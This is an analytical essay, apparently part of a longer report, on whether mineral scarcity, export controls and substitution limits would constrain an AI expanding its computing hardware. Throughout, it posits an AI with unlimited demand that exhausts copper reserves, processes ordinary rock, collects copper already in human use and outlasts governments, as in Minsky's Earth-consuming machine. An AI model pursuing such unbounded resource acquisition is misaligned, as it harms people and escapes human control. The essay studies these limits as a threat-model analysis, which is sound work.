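A *by-product metal* is one that producers recover mainly while refining another metal, the *host*. Gallium's main host is aluminium. Indium comes from zinc ore, and germanium from zinc ore and some coal. The IEA warns that the supply of by-product metals responds less to price than the supply of metals mined for their own sake.

At first, though, the supply of a by-product can respond quite strongly to its price. If gallium becomes more expensive, refineries can run idle recovery equipment and install more. World capacity for primary gallium is 1,700 tonnes a year, so existing plants could produce almost 90% more than they did in 2025. About 700 of the 800 tonnes of unused capacity are in China, and most of the rest is in countries that have stopped production. Crangle puts indium capacity at 1,700 tonnes too, and output at 1,100. Less than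 half of the unused indium capacity is outside China, mostly in South Korea and France.

Gallium supply could go well beyond present capacity if every refinery recovered the metal. The bauxite that industry now uses each year contains 20,000 tonnes of gallium, and recovering a tenth of it would give 2,000 tonnes. The practical maximum is between these two amounts, because some gallium never dissolves and the last part is expensive to extract.

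Once refiners recover all the gallium they can from bauxite, producing more gallium requires producing more aluminium. A tonne of aluminium takes about four tonnes of bauxite, which contain about 200 grams of gallium. At the 2025 import price of $580 per kilogram, that gallium is worth $116, while the aluminium is worth over $2,000. Even if the price of gallium doubled, aluminium producers would earn only a few per cent more per tonne. That would hardly persuade them to build another smelter, so gallium output would depend on demand for aluminium.

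A high enough price would make it worthwhile to process bauxite for its gallium alone. If mining and dissolving a tonne of bauxite costs $150, the 50 grams of gallium in it would cost at least $3,000 per kilogram, about five times the 2025 price. Gallium supply would therefore stop growing when it reached the limit set by aluminium production, and would start growing again only at a much higher price.

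Recent prices are consistent with this difference, although they do not prove it:

| Metal | Usual source | Price in 2021 ($ per kg) | Price in 2025 ($ per kg) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Mostly its own mines | 9.5 | 10.8 | +13% |
| Tantalum (as oxide) | Mostly its own mines | 158 | 180 | +14% |
| Indium | Zinc | 223 | 370 | +66% |
| Gallium | Aluminium | 277 | 580 | +109% |
| Germanium | Zinc and coal | 1,187 | 4,100 | +245% |
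| Hafnium | Zirconium | 781 | 3,800 | +387% |

The prices of all four by-products rose much more than those of the two metals that have their own mines. But China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and indium during this period, which could explain much of the rise in those three. World capacity to produce gallium was nearly twice output, so the limit that aluminium production sets on gallium supply can't explain the rise in its price.

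Hafnium is an even clearer example of a metal that is expensive long before its host runs short. It occurs in zircon, the main ore of zirconium, and the two elements are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. Most zircon goes into ceramics and foundry sand, which don't require separating them. The usual source of hafnium is the waste from making nuclear fuel cladding, since manufacturers have to remove it from the zirconium because it absorbs neutrons.

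Johnston puts world output of zirconium concentrates at about a million tonnes in 2025. Zircon typically contains about one part hafnium to fifty parts zirconium, so those concentrates would contain very roughly 10,000 tonnes of hafnium. Matheson's industry estimate of hafnium production was 138 tonnes, between 1% and 2% of that. Chipmakers who want more hafnium need more plants to separate it from zirconium, and the zircon to supply those plants is already being mined.

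### Two views of depletion

Suppose an AI used up the spare output of every by-product and all the good deposits. Economists and geologists disagree about how to think about that situation. Tilton (2019) contrasts two ways in *On Borrowed Time*, an essay based on a 2002 lecture.

On the *fixed-stock view*, the Earth contains a finite amount of copper, and people will eventually use it all. Dividing the stock by the amount used each year gives the time left. On the *opportunity-cost view*, copper's scarcity depends on how much people must give up to get another tonne, usually measured by its price after inflation. Costs rise as miners turn to worse deposits, but better technology lowers them. If costs rise faster than technology can reduce them, people give up one use of copper after another, and stop buying it long before it runs out.

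If the stock of an element is fixed, supply continues normally until it runs out, perhaps with little warning. On the rising-cost view, people have decades of warning from rising prices, which also encourage them to explore, recycle and find substitutes.

Tilton prefers the opportunity-cost view because the fixed-stock view requires choosing which stock to count, and the right choice depends on future technology. In his later paper, he calculates that copper reserves would last about 40 years at current production, copper resources a little over 300 years, and all the copper in the crust 84 million years. Historical prices also support his view. Studies of long-run prices find that some metals, such as aluminium and nickel, became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, while most show no significant trend. No metal in these studies shows a significant long-run price rise, even though use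 grew enormously.

He admits that prices leave out costs producers do not pay, such as pollution, and that they rise for reasons other than depletion, including wars and embargoes. He also admits that past trends do not guarantee future ones. The price rises in the table above are therefore weak evidence of depletion, since they cover only four years and include a period of export controls.

An expanding AI would also differ from the economy that produced this evidence. The opportunity-cost view relies partly on buyers giving up when a metal becomes too expensive. An AI with unlimited demand for hardware would keep buying until it had a better use for the same energy and machines. It would still face opportunity costs, but it would stop only when they were much higher.

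How long an element lasts also depends on how fast production grows. Tilton calculates that if copper production grew by 2% a year, the 84 million years would shrink to 723. If an AI doubled production every year, starting from today's level, it would exhaust present reserves in five and a half years and all the copper in the crust in about 26. Explorers and inventors would not get decades of warning from prices, so they would have much less time to respond. No mining industry could grow that fast with present machines, but the fixed-stock view would again be useful for anything that could.

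### The mineralogical barrier

The figure of 84 million years includes all the copper in ordinary rock. Skinner argued in 1976, and again in his 1979 paper, that the cost of extracting copper jumps sharply between ore and ordinary rock. He called this jump the *mineralogical barrier*.

In ore, copper forms small grains of minerals such as chalcopyrite, a compound of copper, iron and sulfur. Miners crush the rock and separate these grains physically, usually by making them stick to bubbles and float. They discard the rest, so only a small amount of concentrate goes through smelting, which uses a lot of energy. In ordinary rock, most copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of other minerals, especially a dark mica called biotite. Even very fine crushing cannot separate these atoms, so a plant would have to break down those crystals chemically to get the copper out.

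Skinner calculated the energy needed to obtain a kilogram of copper from rock containing 0.1% copper. It would take about 580 megajoules if the copper were in sulfide grains and about 5,700 megajoules, nearly ten times as much, if it were in biotite. The larger figure is equivalent to burning 188 kilograms of coal. The ores of his time, which contained about 0.7% copper, needed around 120 megajoules per kilogram. Moving from sulfide ores to ordinary rock would raise the energy more than tenfold, because sulfide ores seldom contain less than 0.1% copper and ordinary rock contains less than that. At 0.01%, his method gives 56,000 megajoules per kilogram.

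He expected a similar barrier for every metal that makes up less than 0.01% of the crust, which includes all the metals in the table of nine elements except silicon and aluminium. He estimated that only between 0.001% and 0.01% of such a metal is in ore minerals. That would reduce Tilton's 84 million years of copper to between 840 and 8,400 years at current production, or about 145 to 260 years if production grew by 2% a year.

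The chemistry behind the barrier is well founded, since geologists can observe where copper atoms sit in a rock. The size of the jump in energy is much less certain. Nobody was extracting copper from biotite mica, so Skinner took an energy estimate for extracting alumina from clay and scaled it up in proportion to the lower metal content. That assumes a plant must treat all of the mica as intensively as the clay. A process that dissolved copper while leaving most of the crystal intact could use far less energy. But he also optimistically assumed that miners could separate the mica from the rest of the rock without losing any.

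Tilton takes the argument seriously but notes that it rests largely on theory, because companies have had no commercial reason to experiment with such poor rock. He describes a *cumulative supply curve*, which shows the total amount of a metal that miners could ever extract at each price. If the curve rises gently, technology can probably keep up with depletion. Skinner's argument implies that the curve has a steep section or even a gap. Prices have not risen over the long run, but that doesn't settle the question, because miners have not yet reached any steep section.

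There may also be intermediate sources. Skinner mentioned manganese oxide nodules on the deep-sea floor, some containing up to 1.5% copper. Extracting that copper would take more energy than extracting it from sulfide ore but much less than from common rock. He doubted that most other scarce metals had such a source. Prospectors had found unexpected kinds of deposit before, including new ores of beryllium and niobium, but he thought more such discoveries were unlikely for copper, lead, zinc and nickel.

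Recovering copper as a by-product may be another way around the barrier. Gallium is already produced this way. It is scattered through the crystals of another element's minerals, as copper is in the rock from which Skinner expected it to be so expensive to extract. Gallium is affordable because aluminium refiners dissolve the mineral anyway and pay most of the cost. An AI that took ordinary rock apart for its silicon, aluminium and iron could likewise recover the copper, with less extra energy than Skinner expected extracting it to take.

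For copper, the barrier looks more like a large extra demand for energy and machinery than an absolute limit. An A100 contains 1,374 grams of copper. By Skinner's conversion between fuel and electricity, extracting that much from biotite rock at 0.1% copper would take about as much energy as a 400-watt card uses in 73 days. At 0.01%, it would take about two years' worth, and a plant would have to process at least 14 tonnes of rock per card. An owner who can supply the power to run the card for several years could probably meet that demand too.

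### Recycling and metal already in use

Computing does not destroy atoms. A worn-out processor contains the same copper and hafnium as it did when new. Tilton observes that the world has as much iron and platinum as it did a thousand years ago, apart from a little that people have shot into space and a little that meteorites have brought. Helium, which chipmakers use, is an exception because it escapes from the atmosphere into space.

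With perfect recycling, a finite stock of an element would limit how much hardware could exist at one time, but not how many machines an AI could build over the years. The AI could replace old processors with better ones made from the same atoms.

Real recycling loses some metal each time. If 90% of an element survives each replacement of the hardware, less than half is left after seven replacements. If 99% survives, it takes 69. New supply can make up the losses, and the amount of an element that an AI could keep in use indefinitely is then:

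**Amount in use = yearly supply × lifetime of the hardware ÷ share lost at each replacement**

How much hardware a small, steady supply of an element can sustain depends heavily on how well the owner recycles. Suppose an AI used 900 tonnes of gallium a year, equal to the whole 2025 output, in equipment that lasts three years. Without recycling, it could keep 2,700 tonnes in use. If it recycled and lost 10% at each replacement, it could keep 27,000 tonnes in use, and if it lost only 1%, 270,000 tonnes. Building up these larger stocks would take decades at a 10% loss and centuries at 1%.

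Recyclers recover very little of most minor metals from discarded products. Scrap is either *new scrap*, which is factory waste, or *old scrap*, which comes from used products. Recycling new scrap only reduces the waste in manufacturing. Schnebele reports substantial recycling of new gallium scrap but none of old scrap, and Johnston describes the recycling of hafnium metal as minimal. According to Tolcin, some recyclers recover germanium from old military lenses. Tantalum scrap may supply up to 30% of what American processors use, but most of it comes from electronics factories and from alloys and cutting tools.

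The minor metals are harder to recover than copper, as a discarded A100 shows. Copper makes up about 90% of the card's weight, so the card is over a hundred times richer in copper than typical ore. Hafnium is hard to recover because chips use so little of it, in thin films. If the card's chips held only one flat film of hafnium oxide, with 22 micrograms of hafnium, the card would be about 15 parts per billion hafnium, some 200 times poorer than ordinary rock. Removing the chips from the card first would help a great deal, since the bare silicon would contain about 9 parts per million, a few times more than rock, but it would still be far from a rich source.

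Copper is easier to recycle, but much of the recycled supply is factory scrap. Flanagan reports that scrap provided about 30% of the US copper supply in 2025. Of this, 760,000 tonnes came from factories and only 160,000 tonnes from used products, so used products provided about 5% of the total supply. This is partly because copper stays in use for a long time. About 42% of American copper products go into buildings, 23% into electrical and electronic goods, and 18% into vehicles and other transport.

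Miners had extracted about 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015 and have extracted roughly 200 million more since then. This total is not far below today's reserves of 980 million tonnes. Some of the mined copper is in landfills or at the bottom of the sea, and nobody knows exactly how much is still in use. But much of it is nearly pure metal, which takes far less energy to recycle than ore takes to mine and smelt. If an AI could collect three-quarters of it, or 600 million tonnes, it would have enough for about 440 billion A100 cards, not counting the copper needed for the rest of the data centres. Most of that copper is in wires, pipes and motors that people are using.

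## Export controls and supply shocks

China makes nearly all the world's primary gallium, so its government can make the metal scarce for foreign buyers by restricting exports, even if the amount in the ground stays the same. For an AI that has to buy its materials, the "obtainable" amount in premise 2 therefore depends partly on politics.

Since 2022, two wars and a trade dispute have interrupted supplies of several elements that chipmakers use. These interruptions are natural experiments that show what happens to production when supply suddenly falls.

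### The controls on gallium, germanium and antimony

China began requiring export licences for eight gallium products and six germanium products on 1 August 2023, according to the Mining.com article *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. China added antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition, in September 2024.

In December 2024, China issued a stricter notice aimed at the United States. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, describes its two clauses. The first banned exports of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second banned almost all exports of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)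 calls the ban retaliation for American limits on chip sales to China.

China suspended the second clause in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November China extended it to 27 January 2027.

China still requires export licences and bans military sales. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA (2026) that China had paused its restrictions on the United States without dismantling its control regime. The wider truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November, the day after the extension, the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China. China's commerce ministry called for talks but reserved the right to respond. The paused restrictions could therefore return early in 2027.

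### Two prices for the same metal

In 2026, the IEA found that gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The gap began to open soon after licensing started. According to the US International Trade Commission, the price of gallium rose by 18% in yuan between July and October 2023, but by 68% on the world market.

Chinese buyers pay about a fifth of the European price for gallium. Shrinking deposits would raise the price in China too, so most of the European price reflects the difficulty of getting gallium out of China. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the effect on Europe, because controls that keep metal in China also lower the price there.

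Tungsten's price rose sixfold in a rally that lasted into early 2026. This rise is harder to attribute to export controls alone, because the IEA says strong demand also contributed to the increase in minor-metal prices.

S&P Global reports that American manufacturers described "acute" shortages of critical minerals, particularly germanium, in an April 2025 industry survey, while the ban was in force. The survey did not measure how much production they lost.

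### A model of a complete cut-off

Nedal Nassar and colleagues at the US Geological Survey used a three-step model to estimate what the United States would lose if China stopped all gallium and germanium exports for a year (*Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, USGS, 2024).

1. **Find the new price outside China.** The team subtracted China's exports from supply, allowed for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, and calculated the price at which the remaining supply would match demand. This depends on *price elasticities*, which measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. For gallium, they estimated that a 1% price rise reduces demand by about 0.53% and raises supply by about 0.40%.
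2. **Find how much metal American industry loses.** The model assumes that the United States loses the same share of its supply as every other country outside China.
3. **Trace the loss through the economy.** The team used a table of what 405 American industries buy from each other. A computer searched for the pattern of production closest to the original one that used no more gallium than remained. The model also deducted the higher cost of gallium from the profits of the industries that use it.

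The price and the quantity are linked by a simple formula:

**Share of supply lost = 1 − (new price ÷ old price)^(price elasticity of demand)**

If China stopped all exports, the price of gallium outside China would rise to about 2.6 times its old level. With an elasticity of −0.53, buyers would lose 39.5% of their supply. The price of germanium would rise only 26%, and buyers would lose about 5.5% of their supply, because other countries have more germanium refineries and larger stocks. Those stocks alone could replace up to 58% of China's germanium exports for the year.

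Losing the gallium would reduce American GDP by $3.1 billion, or 0.013%, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Losing the germanium would cost $0.4 billion, and losing both would cost $3.4 billion. China's net exports of gallium in 2022 were 159 tonnes, worth about $44 million at the 2021 import price. The modelled loss from gallium to the United States alone is 70 times that. Higher gallium prices account for only 6% of the loss, and the rest comes from goods that factories could no longer make.

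CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip* gives a much larger estimate, which it attributes to USGS, of a $602 billion loss from a disruption of only 30% of gallium supply. This figure may come from an older USGS model. Nassar and colleagues explain that the model treated an industry's whole output as dependent on a mineral even if only a small part of the output contained it. That is a bad assumption for gallium, since most chips are silicon, so the smaller estimate is more credible.

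The smaller estimate may still be too low because the model leaves out imported devices, whose American buyers would also suffer if foreign factories could not get Chinese gallium. On the other hand, the estimate may be too high because the model also leaves out customers switching between products, such as from fibre-optic cable to wireless links. The model covers only one year, and Nassar told Metal Tech News (2024) that developing new supplies or substitutes often takes far longer.

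### The shortage of indium phosphide wafers

The supply shock most likely to have slowed the building of AI data centres involves indium phosphide, which is used to make the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Laser makers buy it as wafers, and China has required export licences for it since February 2025.

The American company AXT is the world's second-largest producer of indium phosphide wafers, but it makes most of its wafers in China. It received its first export permits only in June 2025, and its sales recovered as permits arrived. Semiconductor Today reports that AXT's quarterly revenue from indium phosphide was $3.8 million in early 2025, $8 million at the end of that year and $13.6 million in early 2026. North America's share of the company's total revenue fell from 6% to 1% over the year.

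In *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, Chen and Mo report that the price of a 6-inch wafer rose 250% to $5,000 after the controls began. China approved another batch of exports in late May 2026, but in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*, Han (2026) found that companies in the supply chain considered the relief limited.

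Demand has also grown very quickly, so licences are only part of the problem. Lumentum, a large American laser maker, said in July 2026 that it was shipping over 30% less than customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*. But Lumentum gets its wafers mainly from two Japanese companies, Sumitomo and JX Advanced Metals, and Sumitomo told Reuters that China's controls had not affected its production. So Lumentum's shortfall probably has more to do with demand exceeding what its factories can make. Its competitor Coherent is more exposed to the licences because it relies mainly on AXT.

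Both companies are expanding, so the shortage has slowed growth rather than reduced output. No data-centre operator appears to have published how much computing capacity it lost.

There is no comparable shortage of indium itself. A 6-inch wafer 0.65 millimetres thick weighs about 55 grams and contains about 43 grams of indium, worth $16 at the 2025 price. The wafer's price has risen by about $3,600, over 200 times the value of that indium. World output of 1,100 tonnes a year would make about 25 million wafers, ignoring losses.

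A recent deal shows how little indium the industry needs. Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* (2026) reports that a Chinese company signed a letter of intent to supply Coherent's European factories with at least $601 million worth of 6-inch indium phosphide wafers over three years. At $5,000 each, that would be about 120,000 wafers containing 5 tonnes of indium, less than 0.5% of one year's world output. The exports will need licences.

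The shortages are of factories that can grow large crystals with few defects and of permission to export the wafers. Analysts told Chen and Mo that a new wafer plant usually takes two to three years. Lumentum's chief executive said that building new manufacturing capacity takes three to five years and that the company's optical products were sold out until early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*.

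### Helium after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

War interrupted the supply of helium in 2026. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, and exports almost all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait closed in February, and Iranian attacks shut down Qatar's main gas plant in early March. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported in October that the *spot price*, the price for immediate delivery without a long-term contract, had tripled.

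South Korea, a major producer of memory chips, bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*, chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, although by one estimate, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had several months' supply. Many plants would have stopped by the end of April if they had relied on six weeks of stocks alone.

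Two forecasts from that spring predicted little damage. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, Hutcheson (2026) argued that the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly. In *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), Oxford Economics expected no immediate threat to production. The limited evidence so far supports these forecasts. A chemist told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company closing a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix said there was almost no chance that the shortage would affect it.

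Chipmakers found other suppliers even though China, worried about its own supply, temporarily banned helium exports in July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). American helium exports rose by 70%, and by July the United States had become the largest source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

Chipmakers use only about a fifth of the world's helium. Losing a third of supply still leaves more than three times what they need, so they can get enough if they outbid other users. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer that it would meet at most half of the customer's normal demand and charge an extra $13.50 per hundred cubic feet, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. If every chipmaker paid that surcharge on all its helium, the total would be about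 $180 million a year, less than 0.1% of the industry's sales.

Other helium buyers had less money or weaker contracts. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* describes a University of Chicago laboratory whose supplier offered it half as much helium as the year before, so its staff had to consider which research magnets to give up. A Bloomberg analyst expected shortages to make chipmakers favour their most profitable products, so AI processors would probably be the last chips to suffer.

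Much of the loss could also end when ships can pass. Qatar said in March that the physical damage had cut its annual helium exports by 14%, which is about 5% of world supply, and could take up to five years to repair.

The neon shock of 2022 followed a similar course. Before Russia invaded, Ukraine supplied roughly half of the neon pure enough for chipmaking. Chipmakers drew on stocks and learned to use less. According to Jacobs in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, the crisis also led South Korea to start producing such gases itself and to buy from more countries. No major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon.

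### Whether buyers can pay their way out

People draw opposite conclusions from the small quantities involved. Some argue that losing a few tonnes of metal can stop factories whose products are worth thousands of times more than the metal. Others argue that when a metal accounts for so little of a product's price, manufacturers can easily afford new supplies or stockpiles.

Carmakers provide the best evidence for the first view. In April 2025, China restricted exports of seven rare earths, which are used in electric motor magnets. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, but the IEA reports that some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production. When China announced wider rare-earth controls that October, the IEA estimated that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the production that depends on these materials,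 and any likely loss would be far smaller.

Good data also support the second view. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1%. It gives no figure for processors, but the copper in an A100 is worth about $15, and the card sold for around $10,000. Minerals make up a larger share of the price of some of the equipment around the processor. Materials such as copper account for 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables.

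Even if buyers can pay for new refineries, they cannot get metal from them immediately. Outside the leading country, a new refinery costs from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Manufacturers of AI hardware could absorb those costs, but a refinery also needs equipment and trained staff. The IEA notes that only one or two companies make the special equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Until the new plant works, a buyer can only use stocks or get metal that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

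Stockpiles built in advance can cover that gap cheaply. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. A stockpile of 159 tonnes of gallium, enough to replace China's net exports for 2022, would cost about $92 million at the 2025 import price. By comparison, Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum in March 2026, partly to secure optical components.

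Governments have not always prepared well. The United States has a reserve of germanium but none of gallium, and it sold its federal helium reserve in 2024, less than two years before the shortage. A stockpile of rare metals also does not protect against shortages of common elements such as sulphur. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade, and the price of sulphuric acid, which refiners need to process copper and rare earths, surged.

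### Which actors a shock can stop

These shocks lasted for different lengths of time and affected different buyers:

| Shock | Duration up to late November 2026 | Buyers most exposed | Reported effect on computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | Over three years, still in force | Foreign companies without a licence | Higher prices |
| Chinese ban on sales to the United States | 11 months, now suspended | American companies | Complaints of shortages, no measured loss of chips |
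| Chinese licences for indium phosphide | 21 months, still in force | Laser makers that buy wafers made in China | Late deliveries and dearer wafers |
| Loss of Qatari helium | Nine months, continuing | Buyers that relied on Qatar or had weak contracts | Higher prices, no known plant closures |
| Loss of Ukrainian neon | Began in 2022, now over | Chipmakers that relied on Ukraine | Higher prices and changes to processes |

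An export control usually stops only some actors. While American companies could not buy Chinese gallium directly, Chinese companies could buy it at a fraction of the European price. An AI that worked for a company in China or controlled the refineries would not have faced that shortage. Export controls would also not limit the machine in Minsky's scenario, which consumes the whole Earth, because no government would remain to enforce them.

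If an AI still had to buy its hardware through ordinary American or European companies, a determined government could hold up the supply of some component for two to five years, judging by how long new plants take to build. Any stocks and other suppliers would shorten the delay. A few years might matter a great deal to an AI competing with rivals, but the delay would not permanently limit how much hardware it could build.

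A government that imposes export controls may also hurt its own companies. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* describes how Chinese companies dominate the assembly of optical modules for data centres but depend on Western companies for parts. Those Western companies in turn depend on Chinese raw materials. If China withheld indium phosphide for long enough, its own module makers could run short of lasers.

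## Whether common materials can replace scarce ones

Stockpiles and new suppliers can end a temporary shortage, but an AI facing a permanent one would have to find a substitute. Premise 3 of the scarcity argument, that nothing can replace the scarce elements well enough, amounts to a prediction that the AI would not find an adequate substitute.

A company may reject a substitute that makes its product slightly worse than a competitor's. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would accept worse computers if it could build and power enough extra ones.

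### Four levels of substitution

The simplest substitution is to use a different element in the same part. Most small ceramic capacitors on circuit boards once had internal layers of palladium or a palladium alloy, and most now use nickel. The capacitor's shape and function stay the same, so engineers don't have to redesign the board.

Engineers can also change the material or design of the whole part. A designer who cannot get tantalum capacitors can use ceramic ones instead, usually in larger numbers, as Nvidia seems to have done on the A100.

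A more drastic step is to find another way to perform the function. Telephone companies used to send calls through copper wire. Menke's *Cornucopians and Conservation* points out that optical fibres and radio waves have mostly replaced it. Data centres also use optical fibre over distances where copper cables would lose too much of the signal.

As a last resort, a builder can do without a scarce element and accept a worse machine. Commercial processors had no hafnium in their gate insulators before 2007, so a chipmaker without it could go back to silicon dioxide, keep the layer thick enough to prevent leakage, and accept larger and slower transistors.

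Failure at one level is weak evidence of failure at the others. Copper's excellent conductivity did not save the copper telephone line.

### Goeller, Weinberg and Simon

In *Age of Substitutability* (*Science*, 1976), Harold Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that society could eventually live on practically inexhaustible materials with little loss in its standard of living. It would build mostly with glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium. The exceptions were phosphorus, a few trace elements that farming needs, and fossil fuels. Their test case was mercury, a rare metal with many specialised uses.

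Geology supports part of this argument. *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (Ayres, 2005) reports that twelve elements, including silicon, aluminium, iron and magnesium, make up 99.23% of the continental crust. These elements form the minerals of ordinary rock, so Skinner's mineralogical barrier, the jump in the energy needed to extract an element from common rock instead of ore, does not apply to them. A society that built with them would need a lot of energy but would not need to find rare deposits.

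The exceptions matter less for machines than for people. Crops need phosphorus and trace elements, whereas a chip needs only a trace of phosphorus as a dopant. Fossil fuels supply energy, which an AI could get in other ways, and raw material for plastics. Ayres considered them irreplaceable as chemical building blocks, but chemists have known for over a century how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. Making methane this way takes more energy than pumping natural gas out of the ground.

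Ayres also tested the view that capital can replace all natural resources by asking whether people could make a barren planet habitable within 200 years, given only sunlight, water and average rock. He thought not, mainly because people need oxygen, food and a mild climate. These are good reasons to doubt that people could manage without nature, but they don't apply as well to a data centre, which needs neither food nor oxygen. His other objections apply better to machines. He argued that people have probably already found the best material for some uses, such as glass for windows, and that a vehicle will always need some structural material, however clever the design. Likewise, a computer will always need conducting and insulating materials.

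The economist Julian Simon reached a conclusion similar to Goeller and Weinberg's by considering how people respond to scarcity. He observed that people want the services a material provides, such as carrying a message or holding hot soup, and rarely care about the material itself. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses it more sparingly or provides the service in another way. In the past, these efforts left people with cheaper services than before the shortage. Simon expected this to continue, and held that the supply of copper has no meaningful limit for human purposes.

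Simon's argument doesn't depend on a list of substitutes, which makes it appealing but also weakens it. He extrapolated from a period of much slower growth than an AI might achieve. He also relied on a larger population producing more inventors. An AI that could do engineering might supply far more inventive effort than any human population, but it would also need the inventions much sooner.

Simon conceded that the amount of copper in the Earth is finite but denied that this matters in practice. The limit may well not matter to people who want somewhat more of each service every year, but it could matter to an AI with unlimited demand for computation.

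### Scoring the substitutes for 62 metals

*On the materials basis of modern society* (Graedel, Harper and colleagues, 2013) examined 62 metals and metalloids, and assessed how well the best available substitute for each could replace it in its current uses if supply fell short. Metalloids are elements, such as silicon and germanium, that have some of the properties of metals. The assessment had four steps.

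1. **List the major uses.** For each metal, they identified the uses that made up at least 80% of consumption by mass in 2008, typically three to five uses. Where no statistics existed, they asked producers, traders and designers.
2. **Find the best substitute for each use.** They searched the literature and interviewed materials scientists, and recorded the best candidate even if it was a bad one.
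3. **Rate its performance.** They called it exemplary, good, adequate or poor, which count as 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 points.
4. **Combine the ratings.** Each metal receives a score from 0, if exemplary substitutes exist for all its major uses, to 100, if no major use has even an adequate one.

Half of all tungsten, for example, goes into hard carbides for cutting and drilling, for which boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Another 32% goes into lamp filaments, electrodes, special steels and turbine alloys, where molybdenum or its alloys would be good substitutes. The remaining uses are too varied to rate. Weighting the rated uses by mass gives (50 × 62.5 + 32 × 37.5) ÷ 82, or about 53 points, near the middle of the scale.

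Graedel and colleagues found that none of the 62 metals they studied had exemplary substitutes in all its major uses. For a dozen, the substitutes for the major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. Aluminium and zinc were fairly easy to replace, but copper, chromium, manganese and lead had no good substitutes for their major uses. Yttrium and several rare earths were among the hardest to replace. The team concluded that in many cases, however high the price rose, no suitable substitute would be found without seriously compromising the product.

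That conclusion is stronger than the scores support. The scores describe how known materials would perform in existing products, not what people would invent if the price of a metal rose a hundredfold and stayed there. Graedel and colleagues accept that transformative new technologies could overturn their ratings, but doubt this would happen quickly. They quote a 2012 European study that found most substitutions were still at the research stage.

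The "exemplary in all major uses" test is also much stricter than premise 3 requires. A metal fails if even one major use has a merely good substitute, whereas an AI would need only adequate substitutes in the uses that matter for computing. Most scores barely reflect those uses, because computing takes a small share of most metals. Copper's rating reflects its use in buildings and vehicles as well as electronics, and a use as small as the wiring in memory chips would hardly affect it.

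The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Goeller and Weinberg described how a whole society might live after it had rebuilt its industry, while Graedel and colleagues rated replacements within the industry of 2008. According to the foreword to Smith (1979), *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, Goeller's later chapter in that book considers a period of several hundred years and ignores economic, legal and political obstacles. The geologist Donald Brobst replied in the same book that any estimate of usable resources has to include those obstacles. The findings of Graedel and colleagues are the better guide for an AI trying to outpace its rivals over five years, but they are much weaker evidence about what is possible over centuries.

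### How far output can grow when one input is fixed

How far a builder can stretch a fixed supply depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a scarce metal becomes 1% more expensive relative to everything else. If producers then use 1% less of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 1. If they cannot change the proportions at all, it is 0. The usual formula with a constant elasticity is:

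**Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)R^r]^(1/r), with elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − r)**

Here Y is output, such as the amount of computing hardware, R is the amount of the scarce element, and K is all other inputs, including machines, energy and common materials. Each is measured as a multiple of its starting amount, so all three begin at 1. The scarce element's initial share of total costs is 1 − a. The question is what happens to Y if R stays at 1 while K grows.

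If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1. With a = 0.95, so that the scarce element accounts for 5% of costs, the formula becomes:

**Y = 1 ÷ (0.95/K + 0.05)**

As K grows, 0.95/K shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 1 ÷ 0.05, which is 20. A builder with unlimited machines and energy could therefore never produce more than 20 times the starting output. If the scarce element's share is 0.1%, the cap is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 times.

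If the elasticity is 2, then r is 0.5 and Y = (0.95√K + 0.05)². Output then has no upper limit as K grows, and some output would be possible even without the scarce element. An elasticity of exactly 1 is an intermediate case, in which Y = K^0.95. Output can still grow without limit, but production always needs some of the scarce element.

| Growth in K | Elasticity 0.5, share 5% | Elasticity 0.5, share 0.1% | Elasticity 1, share 5% | Elasticity 2, share 5% |
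|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
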